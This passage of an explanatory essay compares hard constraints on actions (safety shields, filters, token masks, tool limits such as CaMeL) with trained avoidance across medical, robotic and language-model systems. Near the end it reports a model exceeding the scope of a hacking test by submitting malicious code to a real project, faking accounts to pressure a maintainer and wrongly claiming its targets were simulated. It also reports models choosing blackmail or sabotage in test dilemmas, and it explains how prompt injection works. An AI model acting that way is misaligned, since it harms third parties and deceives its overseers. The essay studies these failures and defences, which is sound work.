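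The fixed rules often made glucose control worse overall. Kwon and colleagues trace this to a cycle in which a forced dose of insulin pushes glucose too low, the shield forces a meal, and glucose rises too high again. But the fixed rules prevented low glucose at least as well as the predictive shield in two of the three groups in the table, so they would count as the safer choice for these groups if low glucose were the only forbidden outcome. For type 1 patients, a risk index that counts both lows and highs rose from 5.5 to 9.4 with the fixed rules and fell to 3.9 with the predictive shield. If a hard constraint covers only part of the harm, it can work as intended and still leave patients worse off.

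The shields differed in the information they used as well as in whether exclusion was hard or soft. The predictive shield adjusted its model to each new patient, while the policy stayed fixed. That shield's advantage may therefore come from the extra information about the patient, so the comparison does not show that soft exclusion is better than hard exclusion.

### How far the predictive shield excludes anything

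The predictive shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logit of a flagged action, depending on the algorithm. The action remains possible, so the shield is not a hard action constraint in the sense used here. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent, subtracting 5 from the dangerous dose's logit reduces its probability to about 6 per cent, and subtracting 15 reduces it to about 3 in a million. If the shield flags every possible action, the subtractions cancel out and the policy's probabilities do not change.

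The forecasts also have no effect when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. In this band, small errors made the shield repeatedly recommend emergency carbohydrates, so the researchers switched off the predictive check and relied on the policy. Below 60, a simple rescue rule takes over. The 60–80 band includes the clinical limit of 70, where a patient is already in or close to danger.

The shield has a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast overestimates glucose by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the period it covers. If the shield requires a forecast of at least $70 + \varepsilon$, any action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above throughout that period with the same probability. The threshold of 80 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

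A margin of 10 looks too small for many of the patients. In a test on unseen data, the average forecast error was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 13 for adults with type 1 and 8 for adults with type 2 who use a pump. The average error exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. These averages include underestimates, which do not matter for this guarantee, so they do not give a value for $\alpha$. But in the groups with large errors, the guaranteed probability is likely to be low.

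The shield improved control for most algorithms anyway, perhaps because a forecast can rank two doses correctly even when it gets the exact glucose level wrong. It helped least when the policy was poor, because it examines only the insulin doses that the policy rates highest and can do little if all of these are bad. With PCPO, the fixed rules sometimes did better because they could override the policy completely.

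### Shields that adapt to hidden dynamics

A robot can also estimate how its surroundings have changed while it is moving. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that does this for friction, mass, gravity, damping and inertia. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

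$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ stay fixed. As the robot moves, least squares gives the weights $b_i$ that best fit the current episode so far. The policy receives these weights as an extra input, so both the policy and the shield can respond without retraining.

In the braking example, a single weight could represent how quickly the car slows under full braking. If the car slows at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, the calculation halves the weight and the filter doubles the stopping distance it assumes. This helps only if the evidence arrives early enough. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² gives the same result on wet and dry roads, so data from it don't show that full braking has become weaker.

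The shield leaves the policy alone when the robot is far from any obstacle. Otherwise, it works as follows:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The model predicts where each one would take the robot.
3. The shield subtracts a margin from each predicted clearance. The margin depends on the size of recent prediction errors, so it grows when the model is doing badly.
4. The shield picks at random from the best actions that still have positive clearance. If there are none, it picks the action with the largest clearance, even though that action has failed the check.

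The error-based margin does not apply during the first 100 steps of an episode, because the program is still collecting the errors needed to calculate it. The shield is therefore least protected against its own mistakes at the start of an episode, when it has the least data on the new conditions.

Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of steps that violate the constraint:

$$\delta + \bar{\varepsilon}\,(1-\delta).$$

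Here $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. With the target $\delta$ of 2 per cent, the limit is 2 per cent if at least one action passes at every step, and 11.8 per cent if none passes at one step in ten. Even 2 per cent is not demanding for these tasks, since an unshielded algorithm violated the constraint at between 0.6 and 2.5 per cent of steps in the paper's sensitivity tests. The tests of the shield are therefore stronger evidence for it than the theorem is.

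Those tests used two simulated robots and four tasks. In training, each hidden parameter had a value between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The best results came from combining the shield with an extra training term that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term costs, which kept violations low and earned good rewards across the tasks. Some competing algorithms also kept violations low but earned lower rewards. The others' results varied widely, although the researchers had given all the competing algorithms the true values of the hidden parameters.

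The shield alone also remained fairly stable, which suggests that blocking actions contributed to the result. The combined method took 5 to 45 per cent longer to run than its base policy.

### New obstacle layouts

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested a four-legged robot that has to cross a 15-metre square without hitting anything. In simulation, the physics stayed the same but the obstacles changed. Ten times a second, a policy chooses how fast the robot moves forwards and sideways and how fast it turns, and a separate controller moves the legs. The policy detects obstacles using a laser scanner with a 5-metre range.

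Cinun and Hu's filter uses a control barrier function that accounts for both the robot's current distance to obstacles and what would happen if it began to stop immediately. It checks the distance to each of 120 scanned points at 20 moments over the next four seconds, and requires the robot to finish with extra room around it.

With the checks on the current state and the final position, this gives about 2,760 safety margins. The filter combines them into one number:

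$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \sum_i e^{-\kappa c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is a safety margin and $\kappa$ is 50. The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is not negative, none of the margins is. It can be up to 0.16 below the smallest margin, which makes the filter slightly too strict. A further step adds the limits on the robot's speed. The filter then needs to enforce only one condition, and a short formula gives the smallest correction that meets it.

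Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five maps with the filter on. On these maps, the robot reached its goal in 99.7 per cent of runs with the filter on and 95.1 per cent with it off, which shows that the policy had learned to avoid obstacles itself. Several parts of its training encouraged this, including a penalty for collisions and a penalty whenever the filter corrected it.

They then tested it on three new maps. The small shift added obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium shift narrowed the passages between rows of obstacles. The large shift also changed the obstacles' sizes and shapes. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with any filter left on. They did 500 runs on each simulated map and 30 on each of two real courses.

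| Method | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Filter on current distance | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Filter that also checks stopping | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

The penalised policy did badly even under the small shift. In a separate training study at moderate speed, the same algorithm reached 90 per cent success on the training maps, so a failure to learn does not alone explain the result. This is good evidence that avoidance learned from penalties may not carry over to new states. The filters held up better, as expected when the layout changes but the robot does not.

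However, a filter did not guarantee success. A competing method with its own safety filter succeeded in 94 per cent of runs under the small shift but in none under the large one.

Cinun and Hu did not test the policy on the new maps with their filter off, so they did not measure how much of its success there came from the filter and how much from what the policy had learned.

### A safety theorem and a failure rate of 38.6 per cent

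Cinun and Hu prove that an idealised robot will stay clear of obstacles and always be able to stop if it starts in a state the filter accepts. The tests differed from the theorem's assumptions in several ways, and 38.6 per cent of runs failed under the largest shift.

| The theorem assumes | In the tests |
|---|---|
| The filter acts continuously | It updates every 0.1 seconds, and at top speed the robot moves 20 centimetres in that time |
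| The robot moves exactly as the simplified model predicts | A separate controller has to carry out the commands with four legs, and the robot can fall |
| The scanned points are all the obstacles there are | Some obstacles may be hidden behind others |
| A command that meets the condition always exists | In a tight space there may be none |
| The robot carries out the filter's command unchanged | A final step cuts off any command above the speed limits |

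The filter also checks the planned stop only at intervals of 0.2 seconds, so the theorem does not cover the moments in between.

The model of stopping is optimistic. It assumes the robot's speed decays as $e^{-8t}$, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second stops within 25 centimetres. This requires an initial deceleration of 16 m/s², more than friction normally allows. At a constant 5 m/s², the robot would need 40 centimetres to stop. The filter's 60-centimetre margin at the end of the stop could cover this error, but it also has to cover others.

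That extra room can also leave the robot with no allowed command. The filter requires about a metre between the robot's centre and the obstacles on each side once the robot has stopped. A passage less than about 2 metres wide therefore has no acceptable place to stop, even though the robot is only 31 centimetres wide.

The reported failures combine collisions, falls and contact with the outer wall, so it is unclear which assumption mattered most. Most of the differences between the theorem and the tests were also present on the training maps, where only 0.3 per cent of runs failed, so they seem to have caused few failures until the new layouts left less room for error.

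### The same filter with a different policy

Cinun and Hu also changed how the policy learned from the filter's corrections. During training, the normal version differentiates through the filter, while the altered version treats the filter as if it passed every change through unaffected. The filter itself worked the same way in both versions, during training and in the tests.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs. It also shows what happened without the penalty for being corrected.

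| Gradient | Penalty for corrections | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| Ignores the filter | Yes | 89.8 | 41.6 | 6.2 |
| Correct | No | 95.6 | 94.4 | 76.2 |
| Ignores the filter | No | 76.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Under the largest shift, ignoring the filter's effect reduced success from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent. Kasaura and colleagues had also found that ignoring a projection in the policy's updates could fail badly.

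If the theorem's assumptions had held in these tests, the filter would have prevented collisions under either policy. Instead, the failure rate rose from 38.6 to 93.8 per cent when only the training of the policy changed. The filter's protection under shift therefore depended heavily on the policy it was filtering. A policy that keeps steering towards obstacles may reach situations the filter handles poorly much more often than one that keeps its distance.

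With the correct gradient, removing the penalty for corrections reduced the failure rate under all three shifts, from 38.6 to 20.6 per cent under the largest. This was unexpected because Markgraf and colleagues found that such penalties often improved learning. Under the small shift, success fell slightly without the penalty because more runs ran out of time, although fewer ended in a collision or fall. Perhaps the penalty taught the policy to avoid corrections in ways that suited only the training maps, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

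### Rules that arrive only at run time

Sometimes nobody knows the rule until the system is in use. For example, a robot trained to open a drawer may later encounter a wine glass beside it. A penalty cannot help without further training, because the policy has never been penalised for touching the glass. A hard constraint can apply at once, but changing the robot's actions to satisfy it may push the robot into movements it never learned.

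In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) studied this problem in generative policies, which learn to imitate demonstrations. The policies they used start from random noise and gradually turn it into a short sequence of movements. The same situation can therefore lead to different sequences, such as reaching past an obstacle on the left or the right.

In their terms, an action should be both safe, meaning that it obeys the new rule, and plausible, meaning that the policy would be reasonably likely to produce it. There are two simple ways to impose the rule:

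- Projection gives a safe action, but it may not be plausible.
- Rejection draws new actions from the policy until one is safe. The result is plausible, but the search can take very long if safe actions are rare.

Their method combines the two. It projects the action, adds some noise to the result and lets the policy turn this into a new action. It repeats the process until the policy itself produces a safe action. The starting point for each new attempt is

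$$n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\epsilon, \qquad n = \frac{k}{k+\delta},$$

where $a_c$ is the projected action, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\delta$ is the distance the projection moved the action, and $k$ is a setting. With $k = 50$ and $\delta = 5$, the starting point is 91 per cent projected action and 9 per cent noise. With $\delta = 50$, the shares are equal, which gives the policy more freedom to find a different route.

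In evolutionary terms, this is repair followed by further variation. If the method runs out of attempts, it can still execute the projected action, which prioritises safety over plausibility.

In the clearest test, a simulated robot arm had to move a cube from a shelf to a table. Bhattacharya and colleagues added obstacles that were absent during training and ran 150 trials with each method.

| Method | Collided | Reached the goal | Completed the task without a collision |
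|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80.0 | 75.3 | 3.3 |
| Rejection | 38.7 | 68.0 | 34.7 |
| Projection | 6.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| Project and redraw | 3.3 | 84.7 | 81.3 |

Projection cut collisions from 80 to 6 per cent. But the arm reached its goal less often than with no constraint, because moving away from the obstacles often took it away from the cube too. A count of violations alone would not show this drop. Projecting and redrawing reduced collisions slightly further and restored the arm's ability to do the task.

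A simpler task, in which an agent crosses a flat area, shows how projection changes behaviour. At least 99 per cent of runs finished safely, both with projection and when the policy redrew its actions. With projection, 64 per cent of runs stayed entirely within the area covered by the demonstrations, compared with 86 per cent with redrawing. Leaving that area did no harm in this task, but it could matter when the policy has to grasp something.

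In tests of a real robot arm picking up an apple, the new method completed 11 of 20 trials safely, compared with 8 for projection and 2 with no constraint. The difference between 11 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

These methods also depend on an accurate description of the forbidden region. On the real arm, a camera system estimated a box around each obstacle once, at the start of the trial. An error in the estimate would put the box in the wrong place, and if an obstacle moved later, its box would not move with it. The method also checks only one short sequence of movements at a time. It can accept a sequence that is safe in itself but leads the arm to a position from which every continuation breaks the rule.

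## Language models: restricted outputs and tools versus trained refusal

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a fixed vocabulary. This makes it a policy with discrete actions, so a designer can mask its tokens just as Huang and Ontañón masked moves in a strategy game. But designers usually care about what a text means, or what happens when a program acts on it, and a single token determines neither.

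Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers. The model can look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. To issue a refund, it writes a short command (a tool call), which another program carries out. The shop wants no refund above £50 without a manager's approval, and its designer can impose this rule in several places:

- **The next token.** While the model is writing a refund command, a mask allows only amounts up to 50.
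- **The tools.** The model has no refund tool, only one that passes a request to the manager.
- **A check on each call.** A program reads each finished command and rejects any refund above £50. This is a safety filter.
- **Training.** The model learns from examples of declining large refunds, or from a penalty for granting them.

Masks, withheld tools and checks are hard action constraints. A model that is only trained to refuse can still write the command for a £500 refund, and the program will carry it out.

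### Masking tokens with a grammar

Designers mainly use token masks to enforce a format, such as valid program code or JSON, a common way of laying out data in named fields. A grammar defines which texts are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a method in which a program called a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the mask removes all the others. The method requires no retraining.

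The mask can change the output in unexpected ways. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar that accepts 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. If the program discarded invalid strings and tried again, each valid string would come up 1/17 of the time.

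With the mask, the model still picks 0 as its first digit half the time, because a valid string can start with 0. After that 0, the mask allows only zeros. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the same grammar on a real model by asking it for a binary string ending in 1. Without the grammar, about 90 per cent of its answers ended in 1. When a mask enforced the grammar, every output was valid but only 30 per cent ended in 1. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to masking, which keeps the start of a text even when the most probable continuations are errors.

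Park and colleagues show what the probability of each token should be:

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\; c(w_{\le i}).$$

Here $P$ is the model's own probability for token $w_i$ after the text $w_{<i}$, and $c$ is the probability that the model would finish with a valid text if it continued without a mask. An ordinary mask treats $c$ as 1 whenever any valid ending exists. In the example, $c$ is 1/16 if the first digit is 0 and 1 if the first digit is 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 1/17.

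### Correcting the distortion

Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, which is impractical for real text. Park and colleagues estimate it by generating many outputs and recording how much probability leads to invalid text. They prove that the estimates converge to the right values, but convergence can be slow. They drew 2,000 samples for each of several programming problems. On one problem, their method produced 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for the ordinary mask. On another, where it converged slowly, it produced 69, compared with 363 for the ordinary mask. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the method inefficient in practice because it can take thousands of samples even to start converging.

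Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model in advance to predict $c$ from the parser's state and the candidate token. The simplest version with all these inputs came closer to the correct probabilities than the ordinary mask on 12 of 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for the mask and 16.6 for Park and colleagues' method. The correction changes only the relative probabilities of tokens that the mask allows, so every output remains valid.

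Another approach is to train the language model with the mask on. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complete outputs it produces under the grammar. The model can then learn to avoid beginnings that lead to valid but poor endings, much as a robot trained with its safety filter on can learn to work with the filter's corrections.

### Does a mask make answers worse?

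Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same. At each step, the mask divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, $Z_t$, which is at most 1. The probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*).$$

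This is compatible with the distortion in the binary example. If the correct answer is 10101, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. The mask moves all the probability of the 15 invalid strings to 00000, so it replaces errors that a program could detect with a wrong answer that looks valid. If the output controls a payment or a machine, an error message may be safer.

In experiments on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masks matched or improved accuracy when everything else stayed the same. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several names. When a second model extracted the answer from the reasoning, adding a mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across six models. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the losses in earlier studies came mostly from prompt and format changes that accompanied the mask.

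*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that enforcing JSON with a mask lowered the accuracy of three models by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, while asking for JSON in the prompt changed it by less than 6 points. The theorem does not rule this out, because a mask that covers the reasoning as well as the answer can change the reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests this could hurt small models because they may need to write out intermediate steps, which a rigid format forces into fields designed for software. It is safest to test each model with and without the mask.

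The theorem also fails if the constraint excludes the correct answer. Suppose the shop's grammar requires every reply to be a refund command for between £0 and £50. A customer writes that a heater has caught fire and asks what to do. The grammar cannot express a useful reply, so the model has to choose a refund. In evolutionary terms, the encoding lacks full coverage. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) argues that constraints help with code when the language they enforce matches the language the task requires, and that small models benefit most in that case.

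Output in a valid format can still have incorrect contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. All produced valid JSON over 84 per cent of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4 per cent of the values correctly. When the provider enforced the format for three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. For one of them, the share of valid JSON fell from 87 to 81 per cent, so a provider's enforcement does not necessarily mask every invalid output.

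### Limiting what the model can do with its tools

Rules about tools and data can cover more than the form of a command. They are particularly useful against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. For example, a customer's email to the shop might contain an instruction to send out other customers' addresses.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps such text from deciding what the system does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

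1. A language model with access to the tools reads the user's request and writes a plan. It does not read untrusted text.
2. A second language model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

If the user asks for a summary of an email, the plan contains no step for sending addresses, and nothing in the email can add one. If the plan includes sending a message, the program can check whether the recipient is allowed to receive the data in it.

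CaMeL's exclusion of forbidden actions made systems much more secure in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. It stopped nearly all attacks with little loss in task performance, although a fixed benchmark can include only some of the tasks people might want.

A model can normally look at a tool's result before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's planner has to write a program that handles the result before seeing it, so it needs to know the result's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that it worked reasonably well only after the researchers had added these formats to the tool descriptions. They consider this a modest job that a designer has to do once for each set of tools.

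Better descriptions cannot help with tasks where untrusted text has to determine the steps. The system can plan "find the date in this email and add it to my calendar" in advance. It cannot plan "do whatever this email asks", because only the email contains the steps and the design prevents emails from adding steps. This restriction blocks a manager's honest instructions as well as an attacker's. It also does not check whether information is true, so if the email gives the wrong date, the calendar entry will be wrong.

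Training can also make prompt injection less successful. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow its original instructions more reliably. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, the success rate of attacks fell from 4.2 per cent to zero, while the share of user tasks completed rose from 25 to 28 per cent. Judging from the percentages, there were about 330 test cases, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warns that training gives no formal guarantee and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

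### Safe RLHF and the average cost of a response

Some harms, such as dangerous medical advice, do not involve tools. Developers mostly address these through training. They can show the model examples of good refusals or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

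When a single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, helpfulness can outweigh harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. Training then raises the average reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost within a limit, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains.

Here, even a limit of zero on the average cost allows unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. Suppose 90 per cent of responses have a cost of −1 and 10 per cent have a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit although one response in ten is unsafe. In the earlier examples, costs could not be negative, so safe episodes could not offset unsafe ones.

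*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this kind of training lowered the costs of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to prompts designed to provoke harm. A learned cost model assigned those costs, however, so harms it failed to recognise would not have counted. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the limit on average cost. One requires high confidence that the model is safe, and another constrains the whole cost distribution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty.

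### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

A trained refusal is useful only if it extends to situations that were not in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it had a strong goal and could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

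Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained versions of it on different data.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI declines and reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
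| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is the most informative, because the AI declined in both sets of examples. The sets differed mainly in how much the AI reasoned about its values, so this reasoning seems to have mattered more than the refusals.

Training on dilemmas close to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

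The small set of advice examples did better in the audits. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples look quite different from the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and without this step the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures largely to the fact that most of the safety training examples for Claude 4 were conversations without tools, whereas the tests let the model act. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Avoidance learned in one setting carried over only partly to another, as it did with the robots on new maps.

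All these results come from Anthropic's own models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

Claude can also produce text that breaks the firm rules in Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. The rules have absolute wording and are reserved for some especially high-stakes cases. However, Anthropic teaches Claude the constitution through documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning, and the output layer does not enforce it. Anthropic can add separate safeguards around the model, and an operator can switch those off, as the next case shows.

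### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

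UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

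A model can therefore answer a question about an action correctly and still take the action. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice improved behaviour, but this possibility limits how far their results can be relied on. They report using their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the training of Mythos 5, which came later, probably included them.

Most of the hard limits were missing in this incident, so it is not a fair comparison between training and exclusion. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. The models had internet access, and the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. The task was also set up incorrectly and had no apparent solution, which AISI says pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. In a statement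 quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid such behaviour.

The model could not have reached the software project without internet access, whatever it had learned. AISI now argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

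### Forbidden outputs and forbidden outcomes

Cutting off a model's internet access works because it blocks so many actions. A model that helps programmers contribute to online projects needs that access, so its designer would have to separate harmful contributions from useful ones. Opening an account, submitting code and commenting on a proposal are all ordinary actions, so a rule that only lists permitted tools would have allowed every step of the AISI incident. The harm came from the purpose of the code and the false identities behind the comments.

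Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. With a limit of £50 per refund, the shop's model can still pay one customer £500 in ten refunds. The designer can prevent this by limiting each customer's total, but only after anticipating the problem. CaMeL's data tracking solves a similar problem. A model may be allowed to read a private file and send emails, but not to email the file's contents to a stranger. The program can block this because someone has written a rule about where private data may go.

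Such rules are even harder to write for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and many of them mean the same thing. Banning the word "poison" would block first-aid advice and miss the many harmful texts that don't contain it. In the travelling salesman problem, the designer could exclude invalid tours because validity depends only on the order of the cities, but whether a text is harmful can depend on who reads it and what they do next.

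A filter that tries to judge meaning is usually another learned model. Even if it reliably blocks everything it flags, it can make the same kinds of error as a trained refusal when deciding what to flag.

Removing a tool does not always prevent the outcome. If a shop takes away its model's refund tool, the model can still promise a customer £500 in an email. To prevent that, the shop has to either train the model not to make such promises or check what every email means before it goes out.
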